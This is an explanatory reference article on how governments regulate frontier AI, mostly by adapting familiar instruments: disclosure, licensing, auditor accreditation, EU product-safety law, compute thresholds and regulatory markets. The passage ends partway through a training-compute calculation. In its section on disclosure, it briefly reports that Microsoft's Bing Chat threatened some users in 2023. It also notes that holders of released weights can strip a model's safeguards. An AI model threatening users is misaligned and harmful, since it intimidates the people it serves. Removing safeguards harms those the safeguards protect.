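# New Regulatory Instruments for Frontier AI and the Reuse of Familiar Policy Tools

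## Policy instruments, frontier AI, and what counts as a new tool

Governments regulate new technologies mostly with techniques they developed for older ones, such as licences, disclosure duties, inspections and taxes. The law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, has begun the same way. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers (the companies that train such models) to write a safety framework, implement it and publish it on their websites. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a bill tracker's copy of a later Californian statute, reprints a legislative digest that describes the duty in these terms. The framework explains how a developer tests for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Rules on food labels and share prospectuses use the same technique of requiring companies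 to disclose information to the public.

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, itself a frontier developer, propose a very different arrangement. A government sets the outcome it wants, licenses several private regulators to pursue it, and requires each AI company to choose and hire one of them. An earlier version, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), adds that the private regulators compete for customers but not on how far they achieve the public goal, because the government fixes that. A regulatory market would place each developer under a regulator paid by that developer, whereas SB 53 leaves it largely to readers to judge a developer's framework.

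### Instruments and toolkits

A policy instrument is a technique that a government uses to change behaviour. Howlett (2005), in *What Is a Policy Instrument?*, defines instruments as techniques of governance that involve either the use of state authority or its conscious limitation. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes an instrument that limits authority. The government would encourage developers to volunteer for outside oversight by protecting those that do from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Evert Vedung's 1997 definition, quoted in Howlett (2025), adds that governments also use instruments to win support. A governor who announces a law as the first of its kind may be doing so partly for that reason.

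A government's policy toolkit is the subset of policy instruments that it already has the law, staff and habits to use. For example, aircraft certification is decades old, but it is not in the toolkit of a state legislature that employs no engineers.

Governments can usually choose among several instruments to pursue a goal. Howlett's example is health care, which a government could leave to families, provide through its own agency, or influence by regulating doctors, subsidising the poor and urging everyone to stay healthy. In practice, governments usually combine several of these instruments.

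The best-known way of sorting them comes from Christopher Hood, a British scholar of public administration who published *The Tools of Government* in 1983. Hood's four classes, as Page and McLean (2025), in *Christopher Cropper Hood*, describe them in a memoir, follow the resource on which a government draws:

- Information, which Hood called nodality: a government sits at the centre of many networks and can both send and collect messages. Among the AI options that *Deciding how to respond* (2025) sorts by Hood's scheme are public scorecards and voluntary transparency registries.
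- Legal authority: a government can command and forbid. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, prohibits social scoring.
- Money, or "treasure": a government can pay for what it wants. It might subsidise the tools that companies need to comply with AI rules.
- Organisation: a government has staff, buildings and equipment of its own. The United Kingdom used this resource in November 2023 when it created its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, to evaluate advanced models.

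Hood called a tool an "effector" when it uses a resource to change behaviour and a "detector" when it uses one to find out what is going on. SB 53 contains both. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, the law requires developers to report certain critical safety incidents in addition to publishing a framework, and those reports are a detector. The law also shows why tools rarely fit into a single class, since it uses authority to obtain information. *The Policy Instrument Approaches* (2017), a summary by the International Public Policy Association (IPPA), goes further and treats every policy solution as some combination of the four.

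Hood asked whether classifying policy tools was any more useful than collecting stamps. By Page and McLean's account, he answered that it helps people make sense of complexity and may prompt policymakers to think a little harder. Department of Justice Canada's *There Ought to Be a Law!* lists Hood's scheme alongside an inventory by Kirschen with 62 kinds of economic instrument and another by McDonnell and Elmore with only four (mandates, inducements, capacity building and system change). Hood's scheme is useful for thinking about novelty. If every instrument draws on the same four resources, a new one can be new only in how it combines them or in who supplies them. A regulatory market, for example, uses state authority in a familiar way, to license and to compel, but private firms supply the organisation.

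### Copied, adapted, or without close precedent

Novelty comes in degrees. A government can copy an instrument unchanged, adapt it to the new problem, or adopt something with no close precedent.

New Mexico's HB 60 comes close to copying an existing policy tool unchanged. The bill defines AI broadly enough to cover systems that generate content, yet it calls for disclosure of who owns the datasets and which "factors in the data" led to an output. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, point out that this requirement suits a system trained on an identifiable dataset to predict one thing, such as whether a tenant will pay rent, but not a general-purpose model.

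The European Union adapted existing tools. For high-risk uses, its AI Act relies on tools from European product law: risk classes, documentation, a conformity check (which most providers may carry out themselves) and a mark to show that the check took place. The Act also adds a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which rules start to apply, which products such as toys and lifts never needed. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of computing.

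Requiring companies to hire one of several competing private regulators arguably has no close precedent as a general way of governing an industry, although licensing is ancient and companies have long paid their own auditors. Some proposed on-chip mechanisms, which are features built into an AI chip to report or restrict its use, are arguably new as well. In one version, the chip counts its computations and stops after a set number unless it receives a new cryptographic key.

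Most proposals for regulating frontier AI that their backers call new adapt existing policy tools. A literature review, *Advanced AI governance*, separates proposals that rely on existing authorities from proposals for new laws and institutions. The second group includes licensing regimes, controls on the inputs to AI, and new national and international bodies, so a new law can contain an old instrument such as licensing. "Most" is a judgement based on lists like this one, because nobody has counted the proposals by degree of novelty.

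California's SB 813 of September 2026 is a useful test of what counts as a new tool. It provides for the state to designate expert auditors as independent verification organizations, or IVOs. The statute does not require any developer to engage an IVO or undergo an audit, although the CBS News headline speaks of laws "requiring" independent audits. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) stresses that no state had regulated AI auditors before, but the statute directs the state to align its criteria with existing professional audit standards where practicable. California has applied a familiar tool, the accreditation of auditors, to AI. That may be sensible, since a tool need not be new to be good, but it falls short of a regulatory market.

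### What strains the familiar instruments

The case for doing more than copying existing policy tools depends on frontier AI being different in ways that matter to a regulator. Writers on the subject repeatedly cite half a dozen features, which do not all support the same conclusion.

AI capabilities spread and improve quickly. Ball wrote in 2025 that algorithmic efficiency was rising by about 400% a year and that, with the price of computation also falling, an expensive capability could be expected to become ten times cheaper within roughly twelve months. He gives no source or margin of error for the figure, so it is better evidence that costs are falling than of how fast they are falling. It also concerns the cost of reaching a given capability, not the pace at which the best models improve. Ball concludes that a fixed threshold set for today's frontier will later cover many ordinary models,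 including those of small firms that can hardly afford to comply, and this conclusion does not depend on the exact number. A fixed threshold may also miss models it should catch. Developers learned to make "reasoning" models by training existing language models further with large-scale reinforcement learning, and Ball argues that many thresholds written before that technique would have let plainly frontier models through.

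General-purpose models pose a different difficulty because their uses don't share a common set of risks. Wang and colleagues observe that systems for hiring, credit scoring and tenant screening share a purpose (helping someone decide about a person) and therefore a set of risks, so regulators can write common rules on discrimination and due process. One general-purpose model may screen job applicants, write children's stories, draft contracts and produce code. These uses have only technical properties in common, such as the model's size and training compute, and rules based on those properties cover many uses but address few of them in depth.

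Wang and colleagues conclude that governments should regulate uses and impacts. Ball starts from much the same facts but concludes that regulating uses is not enough and that frontier companies themselves need oversight, because dangerous capabilities are most likely to appear there first. The disagreement depends partly on which harm one has in mind. With a biased hiring tool, it makes sense to regulate the use. With a model that can carry out cyberattacks, the person misusing it may be anonymous, abroad and indifferent to the law, in which case it is better to regulate the developer.

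AI models are easy to copy. A car maker that discovers a bad brake can recall the cars, but a developer that has released a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, has no comparable power over the copies. Ball notes that anyone holding the weights can often remove the safeguards with very little computing. Even when the developer keeps the weights to itself, many copies of the model can run at once, so one harmful use can become thousands before an agency has begun to investigate.

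It is also not possible to infer a model's behaviour from its design. Hadfield and Clark contrast an engine, in which burning fuel moves a piston exactly as the engineer intended, with a machine-learning model, whose operative rules come from training on data rather than from a programmer. A simple model that predicts loan repayment from age, gender and credit score contains four numbers, which an official can inspect and correct, but a large language model contains billions or more. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments regulate drugs despite similar opacity, but they note that drug regulation relies on centuries of accumulated method and statistics for predicting how a substance will act in the body. Comparable methods for AI largely do not exist yet. Drugs also have a fixed composition and a stated use, while frontier models often have neither.

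Ball counts the small number of developers as an advantage, since a government can watch a handful of firms without a vast new bureaucracy. But those firms know far more about their models than any regulator does, and only the developer could take primary responsibility for each safeguard on Ball's list, from checking training data to monitoring for illicit requests. An agency that cannot check this work independently has to rely on the company's account of it.

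Different firms in different countries may supply the chips, train the model, fine-tune it (train it further for a particular purpose) and provide the final product. The EU applies its AI Act to any system on the European market, wherever the provider is located. This gives the EU legal reach over foreign providers, but it does not settle who is responsible when a base model's developer never knew how a later firm would modify it.

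These features make it hard to decide when to intervene. *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that prevention is worth more where harm is fast or irreversible, which favours licences and tests before release. But prevention requires predicting the harm, which is especially hard for a technology with so many uses.

### Five questions for any instrument

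The following questions are this reference's own device for comparing instruments, not a standard test from the literature.

1. Whom does it bind?
2. What must someone observe for it to work?
3. Against what standard?
4. Who enforces it?
5. How fast can the rule-maker revise it?

In aircraft certification, it is clear who is regulated, what regulators examine and what the rules are for. In the United States, a manufacturer needs type certification from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before an aircraft goes into service, so the rule binds an identifiable company for each design. The FAA examines the design and evidence of how the company built and tested the aircraft. Onboard software has its own detailed standard, DO-178C, which the FAA recognised as an acceptable means of compliance in July 2017 guidance cited by Hadfield and Clark. Individual components can be authorised separately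 if they meet minimum performance standards. The FAA enforces these requirements by withholding approval. As Hadfield and Clark remark, everyone agrees with the aim of keeping aeroplanes from falling from the sky. The rules are slow to revise, but approved designs also change slowly.

The same questions soon become difficult when applied to a frontier model. The rule can bind the company that trained the model, as SB 53 and the EU's duties for general-purpose models do. This is the easiest of the five answers because there are few such companies, but it leaves out people who modify or misuse a released model.

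Observation is harder. The EU requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to run state-of-the-art evaluations and adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Wang and colleagues explain that the results are less informative than they would be for a narrow system. A tenant-screening tool, for example, has one task, a limited range of inputs and known outcomes to check it against. Because a general-purpose model has none of these, evaluators test broad abilities, often with multiple-choice questions, and the scores are frequently only weakly related to performance on real tasks.

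The biggest gap is in standards. Hadfield and Clark find that neither the EU Act nor the American government's voluntary risk framework specifies how to measure a harm or how much risk is acceptable. The EU asked its standards bodies to supply the detail, in a process that began in May 2023 and was projected to finish in 2026. A voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models appeared in 2025. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the main international standard for managing AI, a business sets its own objectives and assesses itself against them. Leaving such matters to engineers worked for steam boilers, for which the private Franklin Institute produced safety standards in 1836, because everyone agreed that explosions should be prevented. Deciding what counts as a fair or acceptably safe AI system requires political judgment as well as technical expertise.

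Enforcement varies by jurisdiction. Developers that breach SB 53 face civil penalties. In the EU, a provider whose model meets the definition of systemic risk must notify the European Commission and give the authorities its technical documentation on request. Britain's institute can evaluate models, but according to Hadfield and Clark, the government has not required anyone to use its tools.

Governments and AI developers revise their work on very different schedules. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the EU enacted it in 2024. SB 813 gave California's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to work out how to designate auditors. Nine days after signing it, Newsom issued an order that, according to Mondaq, moved some of the deadlines up by about a year. By Ball's account, developers deliver incremental updates to their models' weights almost every week.

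## Why governments reach for tools they already have

In a 1993 article on British economic policy, the political scientist Peter Hall distinguished three levels of policy change. A government can adjust a tool it already uses, such as by raising a tax rate. It can replace one tool with another while keeping the same goals. Or it can change the goals themselves, as Britain did around 1979 when its government put low inflation ahead of full employment. Hall found that officials handled the first two kinds of change largely among themselves, while the change of goals came through elections and public debate.

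Governments that regulate AI could adjust a tool they already have, for example by changing a compute threshold, or replace it with a new one, for example by substituting licensed private regulators for self-assessment. Adjusting is easier for several reasons, even for officials who know that the existing tool is poorly suited to the problem.

### Authority, analogy and haste

An agency can use only the legal powers it already has. In October 2023, President Joe Biden wanted reports from companies training very large models, but Congress had passed no law on the subject. His executive order therefore relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War statute that lets the government question industry about its capacity. Biden issued the order without a vote in Congress, and President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025 without needing one either.

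The European Union has a stricter version of the same problem. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski and Selbst, 2025) explains that the EU has no inherent powers and may legislate only where its treaties authorize it to. Member states keep control of internal security and crime prevention, but many subjects count as regulation of the internal market. The EU justified its AI Act on that ground, as part of its product safety law. A European statute that treated a dangerous model mainly as a security threat would have had a much weaker legal basis.

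The analogy lawmakers choose for AI often determines how they regulate it, before anyone drafts a rule. If they treat AI like a drug, its maker must prove it safe before selling it. If they treat it like an ordinary product, the maker can often certify it alone, and the authorities must find any defect. If they treat it like a weapon, the natural tools are export controls and secrecy. Margot Kaminski's *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) calls this a "natural transplant", a term from the legal scholars Vanessa Casado Pérez and Yael Lifshitz for moving a rule from a familiar field to an unfamiliar one within the same legal system. Casado Pérez and Lifshitz give the example of wind rights, which were modelled on oil and gas rights despite the differences between the resources.

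Officials also have limited time to search for new policy tools. Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that decision-makers rarely look for the best option and instead stop at the first one that is good enough, which tends to be close to what they already do. Kaminski finds signs of this "regulatory myopia" in AI law. In the European and American texts she compared, drafters repeatedly chose the impact assessment and largely ignored related tools, such as licences that lapse when a company breaks their conditions, compulsory kill switches and predetermined shutdown points. But she infers the narrow search from the texts, and drafters who had carefully considered licensing and dropped it because industry objected would have produced the same ones.

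In their 1972 article "A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice", Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen described organisations, universities above all, in which problems, solutions, people and occasions for decision arrive more or less independently. People often have a solution before they have a problem to apply it to, and which solution gets attached to which problem depends heavily on what is available at the time. When AI became a political problem, audit firms and standards bodies already had methods to offer. So did Hadfield, who had argued for competing private regulators in a 2016 book on law and the global economy before she and Clark applied the idea to AI. The theory therefore predicts that governments will adopt whichever tools are ready, and these are usually but not necessarily old.

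Governments also imitate one another, since a foreign statute is already drafted and adopting similar rules spares multinational companies a second set. Kaminski notes that many regimes have copied the toolkit of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 privacy law. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) of 2022 sorted systems by their level of impact, and Hadfield told a Canadian parliamentary committee, according to openparliament.ca, that Canada had adopted "a product safety-type approach", like the EU. This similarity does not prove copying, because two governments under the same pressures could choose the same design independently. A foreign model also does not guarantee adoption, and the Canadian bill never became law. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Canada still has no meaningful AI regulation* recounts that critics attacked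 the bill for its closed consultation and lack of independent oversight.

### What comes with the word "risk"

Kaminski's main argument is about how lawmakers describe the problem. She studied the draft AI Act, the GDPR, two US bills (the federal Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 and one from Washington State), and the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). All of them regulate AI by having someone assess and reduce risks. She argues that policymakers, knowingly or not, made three choices that led to this approach: they described harms as risks, adopted the tools of risk regulation, and picked one model of it among several.

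The first choice, whether to call a problem a harm or a risk, affects how it is judged. Courts usually understand a harm as something that has already happened to someone, while a risk lies in the future and is spread over a population. Analysts express risk as the probability of an event multiplied by the loss, and societies accept risks in return for benefits. If a screening tool wrongly causes a tenant to lose a flat, treating the case as a harm identifies a victim and perhaps a defendant, whereas treating it as a risk makes it part of an error rate that a regulator may find tolerable.

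The word "risk" comes with what Kaminski calls "policy baggage", the tools, tactics and troubles that risk regulation acquired in fields such as environmental and health law. She also calls risk regulation "techno-correctionist", a term she takes from the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin, because regulators try to fix a technology so that people can use it and seldom ask whether people should use it at all. This tendency is stronger in schemes with fewer bans and licences.

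Risk regulation also works best on things that people can count. An agency can set a permitted level for a toxic chemical far more easily than for unfairness. Where numbers are scarce, experts may present a political decision as a technical one, which Wendy Wagner, another legal scholar, called the "science charade". For example, American regulators who had to infer the danger of carcinogens in food from animal studies chose a conversion factor of one hundred. The figure looked scientific but was a judgement about how cautious to be. The draft AI Act required testing against "preliminarily defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", and Kaminski asks how anyone could test that way for an injury to dignity or autonomy.

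Risk regulation also usually pays no compensation to the people it fails to protect. It lacks the feedback that lawsuits provide when they reveal new kinds of failure, so its rules can become outdated. Regulators can instead update the rules by consulting companies continually, but the companies may then capture the process.

Kaminski thinks risk regulation may be a good-enough fit for AI in many ways, and she does not conclude that governments should abandon it. In a shorter paper, *The Developing Law of AI*, she explains that it appeals because AI harms tend to be systemic, occur at scale and be hard to trace in court, and sometimes have not happened yet. These reasons apply more strongly to a catastrophe caused by a frontier model than to a biased hiring tool, and she accepts that risk regulation is arguably well suited to precautions against wide-scale disasters. Her examples come mostly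 from discrimination and privacy, so her complaint that dignity cannot be measured matters less for frontier AI, but her general complaint about measurement matters more because there is no frequency data for events that have never occurred.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, Bronwyn Howell (2024) argues that managing a known risk differs from acting under uncertainty, and that rules built on risk management cannot prevent harms that nobody could have foreseen. She favors rules for particular uses and better redress after harm occurs. This approach is reasonable where the injured can be compensated, but poor for a disaster that would bankrupt the company responsible. The shutdown rules and emergency drills that Kaminski finds missing have more to offer in that case, because they can work even if nobody predicted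 the particular failure.

The third choice, which model to use, is easy to overlook because the models share a name. Kaminski identifies at least four:

- Quantitative assessment grew up in American agencies between the 1960s and the 1980s. Officials measure a harm and weigh the cost of reducing it against the benefit.
- Democratic oversight follows the US National Environmental Policy Act. Whoever plans a project must publish an assessment of its effects before starting, so that the public can argue about it.
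- Risk-based enforcement spread from Britain's Hampton Report of 2005. A central regulator scores firms or activities and sends its inspectors where the scores are highest. Kaminski calls the draft AI Act a clear descendant.
- Enterprise risk management is what companies do internally and continuously to avoid losses. NIST's framework for AI, which builds on its earlier one for cybersecurity, encourages more of it.

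An impact assessment means different things in different laws. Under the environmental model, it is a public document written once, before work begins. Under the European model, it largely takes the place of a licence, and under enterprise risk management, it is a working paper that staff keep updating. These purposes conflict because employees will record weaknesses less candidly if outsiders are going to read about them, but the public cannot hold a company to account over a document it never sees. The Algorithmic Accountability Act tried to compromise by having the Federal Trade Commission publish an annual report and a database of extracts instead of the full assessments. SB 53 has the same tension because it turns what began as a company's internal plan for managing risk into a public document. Much of the disagreement over whether such frameworks are too vague is about which model the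 law should follow.

### What AI does to regulators' existing tools

Kaminski asks what borrowed tools miss about AI, while Hadfield, Sandhu and Kolt (2023) ask how AI affects the tools that regulators use for everything else. In *Regulatory Transformation in the Age of AI*, a policy brief for the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), they call the habit of listing the harms that AI might cause and applying methods from product safety and risk mitigation the "harms paradigm". In passages reproduced by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, they cite the AI Act, Canada's AIDA and NIST's framework as examples and write that regulators "appear to have taken a leaf out of their traditional playbook". They regard the paradigm as necessary but incomplete.

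Their reason is that AI can disrupt both the people and organisations that rules apply to and the tools regulators use. Health regulators protect patients largely by licensing doctors and nurses. A medical model such as Google's Med-PaLM, which can interpret mammograms and draft radiology reports, moves part of the work to software engineers whom no medical board examines. Canada also sorts medical devices into four risk classes, with wheelchairs near the bottom and defibrillators near the top. This system suits a device with one function better than a general-purpose system whose performance depends on where a hospital uses it. Finance has a similar gap. According to the University of Toronto's (2023) summary of the brief, licensing human traders is poorly targeted when algorithms do a growing share of the trading.

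The brief proposes a "regulatory impacts analysis", a questionnaire for each regulator. Officials list whom they regulate now and with what tools, ask how and when AI will change both lists, and then work out which tools will lose their effect and which new ones they need. In the worked example, nuclear safety, regulators watch a small, known set of operators, but AI that can conduct cyberattacks widens the range of people who might get at nuclear material, so regulators would also have to look beyond those operators.

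The brief illustrates this diagnosis with examples but does not test it on any working regulator. The diagnosis is also not independent of the case for new instruments, since Hadfield is the leading advocate of regulatory markets. The remedy adapts an existing tool. Many governments already require a "regulatory impact analysis" that estimates how a proposed rule will affect the economy, and the brief reverses the question. Still, the point about licensed professions holds without any assumption about catastrophe, and a law on frontier developers would not address it. Hadfield (2026) has since widened the argument in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, arguing that most AI governance work debates which rules to impose, while law must also build the infrastructure for generating and applying them, such as registers of frontier models and of autonomous agents.

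### The AI Act as a product-safety law

In European product law, legislators write "essential requirements" in general terms, such as that a machine must not endanger its operator. The European Commission then asks private standards bodies to turn these into technical detail, known as harmonised standards. A manufacturer that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume its product meets the law unless someone shows otherwise. Before selling the product, the manufacturer carries out a conformity assessment, in some cases with an outside assessor called a notified body, and attaches the CE mark. National market surveillance authorities check goods already on sale.

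The AI Act applies this sequence to two groups of "high-risk" systems. Annex I covers AI used as a safety component in products, such as lifts, that already need an outside assessment. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring and credit scoring. The essential requirements for both groups include risk management, data quality controls, record-keeping, human oversight, and adequate accuracy and cybersecurity. A joint committee of two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, is writing the standards.

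Kaminski and Selbst describe the result as a "legal exoskeleton", with hard law surrounding softer technical standards. They see a threat to legitimacy because private engineers end up deciding what the requirements that protect fundamental rights mean in practice. They also argue that the Act treats AI as a product rather than as a bureaucratic process that makes decisions about people, and so relies on institutions that monitor goods in a market. As a result, it contains no individual right of redress, even though concern for individual rights was a large part of its stated motive.

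The EU's AI Act joins two traditions of EU law, product safety and the protection of fundamental rights. In *The EU AI Act*, Almada and Petit (2025) argue that this mixture can fail if it ignores the structural differences between the two. They organise their case around three themes from the study of law and technology: the pacing problem, the regulatory lens and institutional path dependence. Each theme helps explain something that has happened to the Act since they wrote.

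The pacing problem is the tendency of law to fall behind the technology it governs. Harmonised standards ought to help, because engineers can revise them without reopening the statute, but the standards for the AI Act were themselves late. In July 2026 the EU adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). It moved the high-risk duties for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I products to 2 August 2028. An unofficial guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, puts these delays at 16 and 12 months respectively. The legislators cited the late arrival of standards and guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* reports that the Commission first proposed to tie the starting date to the availability of standards, but the final law has fixed dates. Companies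 can plan around a fixed date, but the standards may not be ready by then.

A regulatory lens is the view of a technology that comes with a legal tradition. In an earlier draft, Almada and Petit (2022) called this theme "a mismatch between means and ends". A laboratory can test whether insulation withstands a given voltage, but a court may have to weigh one applicant's case to decide whether a hiring tool discriminates unlawfully. The 2026 amendments also reflect this lens. If a provider has lawfully sold one "unit" of a high-risk system before the deadline, the new duties do not apply to further units of the same "type and model" unless the design changes significantly. Another unit of a lift is easy to tell from a new design, but when a provider keeps updating its software, someone must decide which update changed the design significantly.

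Path dependence means that early choices make later alternatives harder to adopt. Europe already had standards bodies, notified bodies, surveillance authorities and firms that knew how to deal with them, and replacing the template would have wasted much of the investment in that system. When the standards ran late, legislators kept the design and moved its dates, which in Hall's terms adjusts a setting. They also moved AI in machinery further into the older regime by requiring the Commission to write the AI requirements into the separate machinery regulation, with effect by August 2028. Path dependence is not the only explanation for these changes. Companies had complained about overlapping rules and the cost of complying, and a government that thought the template sound would also have given it more time.

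### Where the template ran out

General-purpose models did not fit product law, which starts from a product's intended purpose, because their makers have no single purpose to declare. The Commission published its proposal in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and legislators added the chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. Kaminski and Selbst note that this chapter departs from the product-safety framework.

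The chapter imposes duties based on the model itself, regardless of its use. It does not require a conformity assessment or CE mark before release. Providers can use the 2025 code of practice to show compliance, but the European Union's legislators stressed in 2026 that such codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption of conformity. The Commission alone supervises the models, rather than 27 sets of national authorities.

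Much of this resembles the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022, which singles out online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, requires them to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and has the Commission supervise them. The AI Act also refers to systemic risk, uses a numerical threshold and relies on central supervision. Similar vocabulary is only circumstantial evidence of borrowing, but it suggests that when the product template no longer fit, drafters short of time turned to the next most familiar one.

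To judge whether a measure reuses an older instrument, it is fairer to check whether the two have the same sort of trigger, duty and supervisor than to look for a resemblance, because every rule resembles an older one if described abstractly enough. The table applies this test to prominent measures now in place, including the British institute, which the government created without a statute.

| Measure | Main technique | Older instrument | Is it reuse? |
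|---|---|---|---|
| US controls on advanced chips (2022) | Export licences above a performance limit | Export controls on supercomputers | Yes |
| China's interim measures on generative AI (2023) | Security assessment and filing of algorithms for public services | Registration and content control of internet services | Yes |
| UK AI Safety Institute (2023) | Government tests of models, by agreement with developers | Public testing laboratories | Partly |
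| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (2024) | Conformity assessment before sale | Product-safety law | Yes, closely |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (2024) | Evaluation and risk reduction, with stricter duties above a compute threshold | Supervision of very large online platforms | Partly |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Published safety plans and incident reports | Company disclosure and accident reporting | Yes |
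| California's SB 813 (2026) | State designation of expert auditors | Accreditation of auditors | Yes |

Most of the rows support the claim, and every instrument has some precedent. The two that support it only partly are more informative. American export controls once restricted supercomputers according to their speed, but the AI Act's compute threshold uses a quantity that older laws had no reason to measure. The British institute resembles an ordinary public laboratory but differs in how its results can be used. A laboratory that tests toys or lifts usually works to a settled standard, and a regulator can act on a failure. When Britain set up its institute, frontier models had neither, so its staff had to develop the tests while depending on developers for access.

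## Disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing applied to frontier AI

Nearly every measure in that table uses one of four techniques: disclosure (making companies publish information), registration (making them report it to officials), licensing (forbidding an activity without permission) and auditing (having someone check a company's work). *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines how well each would work on AI in the United States. Its eleven authors are lawyers and computer scientists, most of them at Stanford. In AI safety, a system is "misaligned" if it pursues something other than what people wanted from it, and they argue that the same thing happens to regulations.

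### Two kinds of misalignment and two tests

Regulatory mismatch, also called vertical misalignment, occurs when the value a government cares about, the objective it writes into a rule and the behaviour that follows do not all align. In the simplest case, everyone complies but the harm continues. Hiring software is a subtler case. Under guidance from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, there is evidence of discrimination if an employer selects a protected group at less than 80% of the rate of the majority group. Many companies treat this ratio as a target for their software and commonly reach it by discarding data that correlate strongly with race or sex. If those data were also the best guide to job performance, the company meets the target but makes worse hiring decisions.

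The second kind, value conflict or horizontal misalignment, arises when a rule achieves its aim at the expense of another government goal. To check a programme for racial disparities, an agency needs to know people's race, but American privacy law requires agencies to collect as little personal data as possible. When President Biden ordered federal agencies to assess the equity of their work, 21 of 25 reported problems with data. For frontier models, the most awkward conflict is between openness and control. Outsiders who can download a model find flaws that its developer missed, but some can also remove its safeguards.

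Guha and colleagues then apply two tests of feasibility. The technical test is whether engineers have an agreed method for doing what the rule requires. For example, they have no agreed method for reliably watermarking AI-written text, though many proposals assume one exists. The institutional test is whether an agency has the staff and powers to run the scheme. Guha and colleagues note that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs went into government in 2022.

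They deliberately leave out political feasibility, which they acknowledge is a large omission. A legislator may choose a weak disclosure law knowing that nothing stronger would pass.

### Disclosure

Disclosure has worked best in securities markets, where companies that sell shares must publish their accounts. Sceptics in this debate attribute much of that success to the institutions around the accounts. Analysts interpret them, share prices reflect the analysts' views, investors can sell at once, and misled shareholders can sue. Food labels have much less support of this kind. By 1994, regulators had largely stopped sampling products at random, and Congress's auditors concluded that year that the accuracy of about 500,000 nutrition labels would depend mostly on the food industry.

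Guha and colleagues conclude from this literature that readers must be able to understand a disclosure and act on it, and that someone must be able to verify it. A more basic problem with AI is that the information may not exist. Some proposals would have developers explain why a model gave a particular answer, but researchers have no agreed way to do this for large models, or even to measure whether an explanation is good. Others would have developers forecast a system's effects before release, but when a model has no fixed use, its developer can write a long forecast that contains little useful information.

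Accurate disclosures can also mislead. Meta trained its Galactica model on carefully curated scientific writing, but it still produced plausible falsehoods, much as models trained on unfiltered web pages do. Anyone judging it by its training data would have expected it to be more accurate. Guha and colleagues therefore prefer that developers disclose how they tested a system and how it performed, rather than how they built it.

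Disclosure requirements have worked poorly within the US government. A 2020 executive order required federal agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses. At most half of the agencies with demonstrable uses did so, and Customs and Border Protection at first left out its facial scanning of travellers. SB 53 now requires frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, and they may have more reason than the agencies to withhold information because they have competitors and trade secrets.

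Developers also choose what to reveal when nobody compels them. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening some of its users. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) complain in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the cause. Other developers could have learned from this embarrassing but harmless failure.

Guha and colleagues favour adverse event reporting, modelled on the databases in which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of harm from drugs and devices. A company reporting an event does not have to predict anything or explain how its model works, and officials who see reports from several companies can spot patterns that no single company would. The approach is weaker where nobody notices the harm or connects it to a model. Near misses are more useful to collect, because officials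 can learn from them before a first catastrophe happens.

### Registration and compute thresholds

Registration sends information to the government, which may or may not publish it. People who lobby for foreign principals register with the Department of Justice, and makers of medical devices register with the FDA. Most proposals for AI call for a government database of developers and models, with details of each model's size, design and training data, and a ban on using unregistered models.

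Officials need a register to connect an incident report to a particular model and to know whom to contact, though registration does not make models safer by itself. Registration may also change behaviour, since Guha and colleagues cite research finding that hedge funds misreported less once they had to register. But the evidence from clinical trials is more discouraging. In one sample, almost 55% of trials had violated federal requirements to report results, and officials had avoided imposing the available fines.

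Someone must also decide which models belong on the list. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, held more than 120,000 of them when Guha and colleagues wrote. Covering only models with "dangerous capabilities" would cut that number drastically, but the field has not agreed on how to test for those capabilities. Legislators have mostly used training compute instead, because a developer can estimate it before training starts.

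The usual estimate for a language model is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the word fragments on which it trains. For every token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations, which gives six. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters in its largest version and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the sum is

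6 × (4.05 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.56 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

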